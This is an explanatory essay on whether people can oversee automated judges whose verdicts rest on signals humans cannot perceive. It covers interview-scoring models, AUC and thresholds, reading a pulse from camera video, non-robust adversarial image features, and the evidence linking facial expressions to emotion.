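# Overseeing AI judgments that rest on signals humans cannot perceive

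## How an automated judge reaches a verdict, and what it means to oversee one

An automated judge is an AI system whose score or verdict about a person, a recording or an image affects a decision. Some assess people from face and voice, for example to estimate how well a candidate interviews or whether a traveller is lying. Others read medical scans and estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. Others try to detect fake images, which software has generated or altered. All work from signals, which are patterns in the input that carry information about the thing being judged. Some signals are imperceptible, meaning that a human with the same input does not notice them or cannot use them, even when looking for them.

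The usual safeguard is an overseer, a person or body assigned to check the system, with the power to correct or stop it. An overseer who cannot perceive the signal behind a verdict may be unable to tell a good verdict from a bad one. How serious this problem is depends on how the system reaches its verdict.

### From a recording to a score

*Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (Naim, Tanveer and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that scores video interviews from face, voice and words. The system is old and small, but the paper sets out every step, and the order of the steps has changed little since. The input was 138 recordings of mock interviews, two with each of 69 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, averaging just under five minutes. Career counsellors asked every student the same five questions.

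A model works on numbers, so the next step is to compute features, which are quantities that the model computes from its input and may use to reach its output. For the face, software tracked 66 points in each frame, measured distances such as eyebrow height, and scored smiling from 0 to 100. For the voice, it measured pitch, loudness, pauses, and finer properties such as jitter (irregularities in pitch) and formants (resonances of the vocal tract). From the transcript, it extracted speaking rate, filler words, and counts of word types, such as "I" versus "we".

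Naim and colleagues chose these features by hand, but newer systems learn them during training. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes a commercial interview product in which a language model turns each transcribed answer into 768 numbers, and nobody decided what each number should represent.

Training also requires labels, which are the answers attached to the training examples that the model learns to reproduce. Here the labels came from nine online workers, who watched each video and answered questions on a seven-point scale, such as how likely the student was to get hired. The researchers combined the nine ratings into a weighted average, Σλⱼyⱼ / Σλⱼ, where yⱼ is worker j's rating and λⱼ is an estimate of that worker's reliability.

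The labels used to train a model determine what its score means. This model predicts how nine online workers would rate a candidate for an unspecified job, and Naim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may not match real hiring decisions. *AVI-Personality* (2026), a dataset of 3,876 interview videos from 646 people, includes participants' reports of their own personality, observers' ratings of it, recruiters' ratings of job skills, and a measure of cognitive ability. A model trained on the self-reports would predict how participants describe their own personality, not how recruiters rate their skills.

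The recordings, with their features and labels, are the training data. In the simplest case the model is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where each x is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Training is a search for weights that bring the scores close to the labels without letting the weights grow too large. Naim and colleagues put all features on a common scale first, which makes the weights comparable. For the hiring question the largest weight fell on words per second (+0.138). Filler words counted against a candidate (−0.126) and smiling counted in favour (+0.101). Second on the list, at −0.134, stood an entry called "avgBand1", apparently the average bandwidth of the first formant. An interviewer can hear that somebody talks fast or says "um" a lot. Hardly any interviewer could say whether a candidate's first formant is wide or narrow, yet in this model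 it carried about as much weight as speaking rate.

A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so researchers hold some examples back as test data. Naim and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the videos, tested on the other 20 percent, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. On the test videos, predicted and actual hiring ratings correlated at about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The test may have been too easy because the researchers split the data by video, and each student appears in two. On average, about four in five test videos showed a student whose other interview was in the training data.

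### AUC, threshold and decision

A common summary of test results is the AUC (area under the curve). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as the probability that a person with the condition of interest gets a higher estimate than a person without it. Take six invented candidates, three of whom the human raters judged strong and three weak:

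| Candidate | Human label | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | strong | 6.1 |
| B | strong | 5.4 |
| C | strong | 4.2 |
| D | weak | 5.0 |
| E | weak | 4.0 |
| F | weak | 3.1 |

Pairing every strong candidate with every weak one gives nine pairs. A and B each outscore all three weak candidates, so six pairs are in the right order. C outscores E and F but not D, which adds two. The AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Naim and colleagues reached 0.815 for the hiring question, which means that when their model compared an interview from the upper half of the human ratings with one from the lower half, it ranked them correctly about four times in five. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI in judicial decisions, cites a review of risk scores that found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

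An employer who wants a yes or no also needs a threshold, the score above which a candidate passes. At 4.5, A, B and D pass, so D gets through despite being weak and C is rejected despite being strong. Lowering the threshold to 4.1 lets C through as well, and raising it to 5.2 rejects both C and D. The AUC is 0.89 at every threshold because it depends only on the ranking. It also doesn't reflect how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose a scan reader catches 90 percent of tumours and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients, which is compatible with an AUC of 0.9. If 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumour, it will flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people.

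The last step is the decision. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* leaves thresholds and pass/fail rules to the employer, and describes the scores as inputs to the recruiter's decision. But if recruiters open only the recordings that score above the threshold, all other candidates are rejected on the score alone.

The inputs HireVue scores have changed. Facial expressions once made up 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score, according to *In re HireVue*, a page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. The company dropped facial analysis in March 2020 because, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, internal research had found that it no longer added much to the analysis of language. Today HireVue scores these interviews from the transcript alone, though a separate English test assesses fluency and pronunciation. Researchers still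 combine words, voice and visual behaviour. The system in *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) scores interviews from all three and extracts timestamped evidence, because a bare number gives a reviewer little to inspect.

### Checking the grounds and checking the results

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risk of harm. One of its examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist can override the tool for a single patient. A clinical safety officer follows trends across many patients, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for conditions it handles badly.

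An overseer can check the grounds of a decision by finding out what the model used and asking whether that is a good reason for the verdict. HireVue does a version of this by deleting sentences from an answer and recording how the score changes. In its model for adaptability, phrases such as "deal with challenges" affect the score, and anyone can see why they might. Alternatively, an overseer can check the results by finding out how often the verdicts are right, for whom and under what conditions, regardless of how the model reached them. Measuring AUC on a test set and comparing pass rates between ethnic groups are both checks of this kind.

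When a judge uses a weighted sum, people can read the grounds for its verdict in the list of weights. A large neural network, a model with many layers of simple units whose settings come from training, has no such list, and interpretability research tries to find other ways to understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three strands of this research. Some researchers build models that are simple enough to understand from the start, such as decision trees. Others try to explain one particular decision by attributing the output to parts of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network solves a whole class of problems. They break the network into components, hypothesise what each one does, and test those hypotheses. They consider the work successful when it lets them predict the network's behaviour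 or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The methods they uncover can be quite unlike human ones. For example, one small network had learned to do clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

There is some evidence that checking the grounds for a verdict is worthwhile where possible. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to mathematics problems. Feedback on each step produced better graders than feedback on the outcome, at every amount of data. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone will miss. Unlike imperceptible signals, though, the steps of a mathematical solution are written out for people to read.

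High accuracy can also be a poor reason to believe a verdict. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a 2016 system by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUC of 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean that about 95 percent of the classifications were correct, but AUC does not measure that. The model in the six-candidate example has an AUC of 0.89 and gets only four of six right at a threshold of 4.5.) Durán argues that the figure does not justify believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of facial traits. Pointing to the inner functions that produced the output would not help either, in Durán's view, because that would use the model's own workings to justify its results. Durán instead wants evidence from outside the algorithm that it is reliable, including sound methods, expert competence and the scrutiny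 of a research community. This is a broader and more plausible way to check results than relying on a test score.

### The argument that oversight fails

The worry about imperceptible signals can now take the form of an argument:

1. To oversee a decision, a person must be able to check what it rests on.
2. The person cannot perceive what it rests on.
3. Nothing else can do the checking on the person's behalf.

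Therefore oversight fails.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so a defender of oversight has to reject at least one of them, though it can be a different one for different systems.

Rejecting premise 1 requires showing that checking results is enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give some support for this in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, self-control, the right intentions and enough knowledge of the situation to achieve the aims of the oversight, even if that knowledge is imperfect. Gaube and colleagues list warning signs for overseers, including an unusual spread of outputs and disagreement with an outside benchmark. An overseer can notice either without perceiving anything in a candidate's face.

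But checking results requires reliable correct answers, which can be hard to get because, for example, an employer rarely learns how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. The check also has to hold up when conditions change. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that this is a problem even for accurate models, because they can be sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulder when the task is to detect Covid. And however low the error rate is, a candidate cannot learn from it whether their own verdict was an error. Someone who rejects premise 1 has to explain why it is acceptable to leave the candidate without that answer, or why the candidate does not need it.

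Premise 2 is false of a system if a person could perceive the signal with a slowed-down video, an enlarged image or some training. It is also false if the model relies on something that people could see or hear all along. Showing either takes evidence about the particular system. There is reason to think that the premise is sometimes true. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that standard image datasets contain many features that predict the label well but are incomprehensible to humans and brittle, meaning that small changes to the image disrupt them. Such features need not be flukes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) compares them to plumage colours that most humans cannot tell apart but some animals can, because they have an additional type of colour receptor.

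To reject premise 3, a defender of oversight must name a substitute for the overseer's senses, such as a measuring instrument, an experiment on the model, an explanation method or a second AI. The defender also needs a reason to trust the substitute that does not depend on somebody perceiving the signal. People have such reasons for other instruments. Durán's example is the microscope, whose makers rely on the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, and whose users belong to a scientific community trained to accept or reject an observation. A second AI would need comparable grounds for trust, because an overseer who cannot check the first AI unaided is no better able to check the second.

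## What makes a signal imperceptible

The second premise of the argument against oversight is that a person cannot perceive what a verdict rests on. People fail to perceive signals for different reasons, and the reason determines whether slow motion, amplification or training can help.

| Why people miss the signal | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| It is too faint | The slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat | Amplification |
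| It is too brief | A facial movement lasting a fraction of a second | Slow motion |
| It is visible, but nobody attends to it | The amount of space above a patient's shoulder in a chest scan | Pointing it out |
| People perceive it but have no name for it | Whatever makes a friend's voice recognisable on the phone | Training and a shared vocabulary |
| It consists of too many small differences to add up | A faint pattern across thousands of pixels | Computation, if somebody knows what to add up |

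One signal can have several of these problems. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in reading subtle signals from video, and describes such signals as very low in amplitude, short and sensitive to noise. Slow motion helps with a micro-expression (a very brief facial movement) only if the camera caught it. At 30 frames per second, a movement that takes a fifteenth of a second fills only two frames. Slow motion also doesn't help with a movement that is too small, because it doesn't make the movement any larger.

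A signal in plain view is not strictly imperceptible, but an overseer who has not noticed it is no better off than if it were invisible, until somebody points it out. If a signal has no name, the overseer may sense that a verdict is right or wrong but be unable to say why, so nobody else can check the judgment. Training can supply names, as when music students learn to name intervals they could already hear.

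### Reading the pulse from a face

The pulse is the model case of a signal that people cannot see but that has a sound basis. Each heartbeat sends blood into the small vessels of the skin. *Photoplethysmography for demarcation of cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma* explains that the green channel of an ordinary colour camera carries the strongest pulse signal because haemoglobin absorbs green light better than red, and green light reaches deeper into the skin than blue. Measuring the pulse with a camera is called remote photoplethysmography. The first researchers to try it used special lamps or custom-made cameras. According to *An open-source remote heart rate imaging method with practical apparatus and algorithms*, it became popular only after Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson showed in 2008 that a consumer camera and normal room light were enough.

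*Advanced signal-processing framework for remote photoplethysmography-based heart rate measurement* describes a procedure that Poh and colleagues introduced in 2010. Software averages the red, green and blue values over the face in every frame, which gives three series of numbers over time. A statistical method separates the pulse from other variation in the series. The software then looks for the strongest frequency within the normal range of human heart rates.

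Averaging many pixels can reveal a signal too faint to detect in any one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a heartbeat changes the brightness of each pixel by 0.1 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, while random camera noise is about 2 levels. The noise hides the pulse in a single pixel. If the noise in each pixel is independent, averaging 10,000 pixels of skin divides the noise by √10,000, or 100, which leaves 0.02 levels. The pulse affects all the pixels together, so it stays at 0.1 levels.

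We can believe the result because a contact sensor can supply the true heart rate. Pstras, Okupnik and colleagues (2025), in *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate*, filmed 35 seated volunteers with a smartphone while recording an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity through the chest. Poor lighting can spoil the video but doesn't affect the ECG, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, made a much larger comparison, with 185,970 videos from 205 people in the laboratory and in daily life. The average error was below 10 percent, or 7 beats per minute at a heart rate of 70, for people with light, medium and dark skin alike.

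Zhu and colleagues note that most methods of reading a pulse by camera get significantly worse with uncontrolled lighting, unfamiliar cameras, different skin tones or movement. But anybody can find out where a method fails by comparing its readings with an ECG, even though they can't see a pulse in a face.

### Making the pulse visible

Software can also show the signal to a human viewer. In 2012 Wu, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Eulerian Video Magnification for Revealing Subtle Changes in the World*, presented a method that works in four steps:

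1. Blur and shrink each frame, so that every remaining pixel is an average of many original ones.
2. Follow the colour of each pixel over time and keep only the variation within a chosen band of frequencies. For a pulse this might be 0.4 to 4 cycles per second, or 24 to 240 beats per minute.
3. Multiply that variation by a magnification factor, α.
4. Add the result back to the original video.

In the output, the face visibly reddens and pales with each heartbeat.

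A variant of the method magnifies movement without tracking any object. Suppose that a pattern f moves sideways by a small distance δ(t), so that the brightness at position x and time t is f(x + δ(t)). For small movements this is approximately

f(x) + δ(t) · f′(x),

where f′ is the rate at which brightness changes across the image. The frequency filter removes the constant part f(x) and leaves δ(t) · f′(x). Adding α times this to the original gives

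f(x) + (1 + α) · δ(t) · f′(x) ≈ f(x + (1 + α) · δ(t)),

which is the same pattern moving 1 + α times as far. In one video Wu and colleagues set α to 10 and made the arteries in a wrist move visibly with each beat.

The approximation breaks down if the magnification is too large. As a guideline, Wu and colleagues derive the bound (1 + α) · δ(t) < λ/8, where λ is the width over which the detail in the image repeats. For detail that repeats every 80 pixels, the magnified movement has to stay below 10 pixels, so a movement of half a pixel can grow almost twentyfold. Beyond the bound, magnification adds distortions to the output. In *Contactless pulse rate assessment* (2025), a driving-simulator study, magnifying colour by a factor of 120 pushed pixel values to the end of their range, and the researchers settled on 20. Large head movements also cause large artefacts that overwhelm the smaller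 variations, according to *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021).

Magnifying the video shows the overseer that something is varying and where on the face, but it cannot prove that the flicker is a pulse. The filter lets through anything that varies at the chosen frequencies, which could include an unsteady lamp or a nodding head. The comparison with an ECG gives a reason to call the flicker a pulse. Software can compute the heart rate directly from the averaged colours, without the magnified video.

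### Features that predict the label but look like noise

When researchers look for a pulse in video, they know from physiology which pixels to average and which frequencies to keep. But a neural network can learn to combine thousands of pixels in a way no theory predicted, and then nobody knows what to magnify. The best evidence that this happens comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people still see the same object but a model gives a different answer.

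Ilyas and colleagues explain many adversarial examples by the features that models learn. They write a feature as a function f of the input x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. In the simplest case there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the data. In other words, the feature tends to be positive when the label is positive and negative when the label is negative. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than 0, if

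E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where inf means the lowest value that an adversary can reach by choosing a change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too small for people to notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

In an invented example of a feature that is both useful and fragile, each of 10,000 pixels is 0.02 units brighter than neutral in pictures of dogs (+1) and 0.02 units darker in pictures of cats (−1), while random variation in each pixel is 1 unit. A guess based on one pixel is right 50.8 percent of the time. A guess based on the average of all 10,000 is right 97.7 percent of the time, because the random variation in the average is only 0.01 units. After scaling, this average is a feature with ρ of about 0.89. If an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.04 units against the true class, which is 4 percent of the ordinary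 variation, the expected value of y · f(x) becomes −0.89, and a model that relies on this feature is wrong 97.7 percent of the time.

Magnifying the picture would not help a viewer, because the random variation would grow along with the difference. Displaying the average as a single grey patch would help only if somebody already knew that the average mattered. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can understand it.

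To show that standard image datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled to people. For example, they took a normal image of a dog and chose "cat" as the target class. They then searched for the small change, within a fixed limit, that would make an ordinary trained model most likely to classify the image as a cat. They labelled the altered image "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new model on the altered images, and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

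In one version they picked the target classes at random, so what people see in the image was almost useless for predicting the label. In the other they shifted every class to the next one in a fixed order, so the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The test accuracies were:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet (animals, nine groups) |
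|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result with shifted labels is more convincing. A model that had learned from the visible content would give normal images the wrong label almost every time. The new model scored 43.7 percent, while guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent, so it must have learned from the alterations. The alterations came from a model trained on correct labels, so the new model was partly learning what the old one had learned. But that information could reach the new model only through changes that people hardly notice, and it worked on normal photographs.

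A developer can train a model not to rely on such features by attacking every training image and still requiring the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained this way got 90.8 percent of normal images right, compared with 95.3 percent after standard training. Under attack, it got 70.9 percent right, while the standard model got none right.

### The dispute over whether these features are real

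*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that usefulness for one kind of training is too weak a test of whether a feature is real. Ilyas and colleagues used supervised learning, which trains models on labelled images. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels: recognising that two altered versions of a picture belong together, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They applied each method to images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then trained a simple classifier on what the model had learned.

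Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy obtained from normal images, and took the lowest ratio across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method and do not capture what is in the image. They also found that adversarial examples made for one supervised model usually fooled supervised models with a different design, but seldom fooled models trained by another method.

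This is good evidence against the idea that any competent learner would discover the same features. But the features may still be useful to an automated judge, because such judges usually learn from labels, and Li and colleagues agree that non-robust features work well in that setting. So an overseer has to expect models to use them.

A tiny change may also exploit an error in one particular model and have nothing to do with the data. Ilyas and colleagues allow for this, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a way to distinguish such changes from those that alter features of the data. They trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points. If a change designed to fool the original shifts the copies' average answer about as far as a real image of the other class would, it has probably altered a feature of the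 data. If it barely shifts their average answer, the researchers call it an adversarial bug, which exploits a flaw in one set of weights.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 percent accuracy with random labels and 33.4 percent with shifted ones. When they used only alterations designed not to affect the copies, accuracy fell to 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about what guessing would give. By their loosest cut-off, bugs made up 64.3 percent of successful attacks when no pixel could change by more than 1 level out of 255, but only 0.2 percent when the limit was 8 levels. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, about 86 percent of bugs went back to the original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label about 95 percent of the time.

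An overseer can use both tests without seeing anything unusual in the image. If a candidate's score changes a lot when the developer retrains the same model from a different starting point, it probably depends on a quirk of one model. A stable score is harder to interpret because every copy may have learned the same bad feature from the same data. Crawford and colleagues also warn that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum and that their method may not work for models whose performance varies a lot between training runs.

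Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a model on images in which only non-robust features predicted the label, and tested it on images built so that only robust features did. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the model should have done no better than chance. On images of nine animal groups, it scored between 24 and 31 percent, where chance is about 11 percent. The two kinds therefore overlap somewhat, though these scores are far below the 49 percent that the same model reached on normal images. Where a feature belongs to a recognisable pattern, an overseer may be able to find out roughly what the model is responding to.

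### Artefact or property of the world

A feature that predicts well and survives retraining may still be a product of the instrument that detects it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, calls such features artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light source is, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine. The jagged pattern Buckner saw predicted perfectly that this was the forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

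The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because people cannot perceive it. Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far supports the claim that emeralds are green, but it equally supports the claim that they are "grue", meaning green before some future date or blue after it. The puzzle is why we expect only the first claim to hold in the future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped us to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust the features we notice but no reason to distrust the rest, particularly in areas such as protein folding, where our ancestors' survival never depended on getting the answer right.

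Buckner proposes three ways to make progress. The first is to work out what causes each type of feature. For example, researchers traced the faint checkerboard patterns in early generated images to the way the software enlarged images, and could then reduce them. The second is triangulation, which means asking the same question with methods that work differently, because an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. The third is to intervene. If changing a feature of a protein produced a predicted change in how it folds, that would be strong evidence that the feature is real.

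The pulse does well on all three standards. Its cause is known, an ECG agrees with the camera, and both readings should rise when a person runs upstairs. Non-robust image features survive retraining and changes in network design, but the results of Li and colleagues suggest that they do poorly when the whole method of learning changes. This makes them more likely to be artefacts, but they could still be real, since a bird's extra colour receptor also detects something that other eyes miss. Buckner adds that whether a feature counts as an artefact depends on its use. A lens flare interferes with measuring a scene but helps to locate the sun. The same feature could therefore be acceptable in one automated judge and unacceptable in another.

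### How imperceptible is imperceptible?

People are somewhat sensitive to the alterations in adversarial examples. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues first showed 38 people altered photographs briefly and asked them to choose between two classes. People picked the class that the alteration favoured more often than when the researchers had added the same alteration upside down. But these changes were fairly large, up to 32 brightness levels, and could have hidden important parts of the picture.

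Later experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one version towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck", although the photograph showed neither. Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just choosing the more distorted picture. Even when no pixel differed from the original by more than 2 levels, they chose the version altered towards the class in the question 52 percent of the time. A neural network that was not used to make the images did so 85.3 percent of the time.

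Earlier studies disagreed about how closely people's judgments of adversarial images match those of machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to an image designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement, which fell to near chance with controls for the choice of images and answers. It suggests that participants had been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This objection applies less to the paired photographs, because both versions show the same scene and its obvious content cannot favour either one.

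Whether a signal is perceptible therefore depends on the viewing time, the question, and how many people answer it. It takes about 2,400 independent answers to shrink the margin of error around 52 percent to two points. A large crowd could show that the signal affects people, but the relevant test for oversight is whether a single reviewer can use it to judge the image in front of them. A reviewer who is right 52 percent of the time barely does better than chance.

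## Whether faces and voices reveal emotion

People can check a camera's pulse reading against an ECG, but no comparable instrument exists for anger or joy. Companies still sell systems that are supposed to detect both from a face or a voice. Whether such a system works is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it measures.

Accuracy on a test set doesn't establish construct validity, meaning that the model measures emotion itself, because the test only compares the model's answers with the labels. Suppose observers label 200 of 1,000 photographs "angry", but only 100 of those 200 people were angry. A model that reproduces every label scores 100 percent but is wrong about half the people it labels angry. If the labels instead record what a director told actors to portray, the model learns to recognise acted expressions of emotion.

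### From a muscle to an inner state

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, breaks facial movement down into action units, which are visible movements that one muscle or a small group of muscles produces. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips.

People can check a claim about an action unit. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that trained coders reach an agreement of about 0.80 on individual units, where 1 would be perfect. Software matches the experts more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, posed, frontal faces, but it does worse on everyday pictures. In a 2017 competition, 38 algorithms trained on a million images were less than 83 percent accurate. That figure overstates their skill, because most units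 are absent from most faces and a program can score well by answering "absent". On a stricter measure, which counts only how well they find the units that are present, the algorithms scored below 0.65 out of 1. Electrodes on the skin can also detect contractions too small to see, so an overseer could in principle verify those too.

The codes contain no emotion words, so inferring emotions from them requires a separate dictionary that links codes to emotions. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies, names several such dictionaries, including EMFACS, and notes that some of the studies inferred emotions in ways that did not agree with FACS. EMFACS assigns units 6 and 12 to happiness, and units 4, 5, 7 and 23 to anger. Barrett and colleagues trace such pairings to Charles Darwin, who drew on earlier photographs and drawings and,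 in their view, stipulated the pairings rather than discovering them.

| Step | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| From muscle to movement | The brows come down | Trained coders, or electrodes |
| From movement to emotion word | "That is an angry face" | Ask observers, whose answers depend on how the question is put |
| From word to inner state | The person is angry | Ask the person, or infer it from the situation |

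According to Barrett and colleagues, no objective measure reliably tells one emotion from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies do find patterns of brain activity for particular emotions, but the patterns differ from study to study. Researchers therefore ask people what they feel, ask observers, or assume that a situation causes a particular emotion, such as a snake causing fear. People can misreport their feelings or fail to notice them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that what the literature calls accuracy is agreement between human judgments. In an interview for Northeastern University's article *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, Barrett said that companies claiming to detect anger probably have, at best, software that detects scowling.

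### How often people make the expected face

Barrett's four co-authors came from different theoretical traditions, and together the five reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019). They covered adults, infants and people blind from birth, in industrial countries and in small, remote societies. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the six emotions that researchers have studied most. They set four criteria that a facial movement must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it:

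| Criterion | What it requires of a scowl | State of the evidence on spontaneous expressions in adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | People usually scowl when angry | Weak |
| Specificity | People rarely scowl when not angry | Most studies do not report it |
| Generalizability | Both hold across studies, situations and cultures | No systematic measurements from remote societies |
| Validity | The person scowling really is angry | Almost never tested |

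Their main figures for reliability come from a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants in total. Some of the studies measured how strongly the expected face went with the emotion, and the average correlation was 0.32. Others counted how often people made the expected face during an emotional episode, and the average was 19 percent, ranging from 15 to 25 percent across the six emotions.

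The final version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), gave much the same result. (This is not the Durán who wrote about the identity photographs.) It covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants, with an average correlation of 0.31 and an average frequency of 22 percent.

Barrett and colleagues call a frequency of 70 percent or more strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent moderate and 20 to 39 percent weak. They adapted these thresholds from work by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner on how often observers agree about which emotion a face shows. It isn't obvious that the same thresholds should apply to how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. But if people make that face only a fifth of the time, a detector that looks for it will miss about four episodes in five.

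Specificity is a problem even for the Duchenne smile, the best-known sign of real happiness, which combines raised lip corners with raised cheeks. People can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

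Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied how experts at conveying emotion use their faces in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. They used 604 photographs from two books in which well-known actors respond to detailed scenarios, such as a biker seeing a Porsche back into his Harley. One group of volunteers rated the emotions in the written scenarios without seeing the photographs, and three experts coded the faces. The actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, and half of all their scowls were in scenarios with a different emotional meaning. The link between face and emotion was stronger for fear, happiness and surprise, with moderate reliability and specificity.

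Other volunteers rated either the face alone or the face together with its scenario. Ratings of the face and scenario together correlated at a median of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone, so the face contributed something but the scenario mattered more. The study shows that skilled performers who want to be understood often don't make the standard faces. Because it used still photographs of portrayals, it cannot show what people do when they feel an emotion.

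As with rare tumours, most alarms are false when few people are angry. Suppose people scowl 30 percent of the time when angry and 8 percent when not, which is roughly what the actors' figures imply. Anger was the main emotion in 21 percent of the scenarios, and at that rate about half of the people scowling would be angry. Among 1,000 job candidates of whom 20 are angry, six angry candidates and 78 others would scowl, so only 7 percent of the scowling candidates would be angry.

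### The case for universal expressions

Ekman's basic-emotion theory holds that certain emotions evolved with their own facial signals. Each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of movements, but real expressions vary around it because people suppress what they feel, follow social rules about what to show, or come from places where expressions differ slightly. An angry person may therefore not scowl. Many specialists accept the main idea. Ekman surveyed researchers who had published on emotion, and 80 percent of the 149 who replied saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice.

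The classic evidence comes from asking people to match faces with emotions. In one study, Ekman asked members of the Fore, a remote people in Papua New Guinea, to pose the expressions they would make in various stories. American students then watched videotapes of nine of them and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. The students picked the intended emotion 73 percent of the time for happiness, 68 percent for sadness, 51 percent for anger and 46 percent for disgust. Their scores for surprise (27 percent) and fear (18 percent) did not beat chance. More recently, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed expressions for 22 emotions, and the researchers found shared core patterns along with cultural variation.

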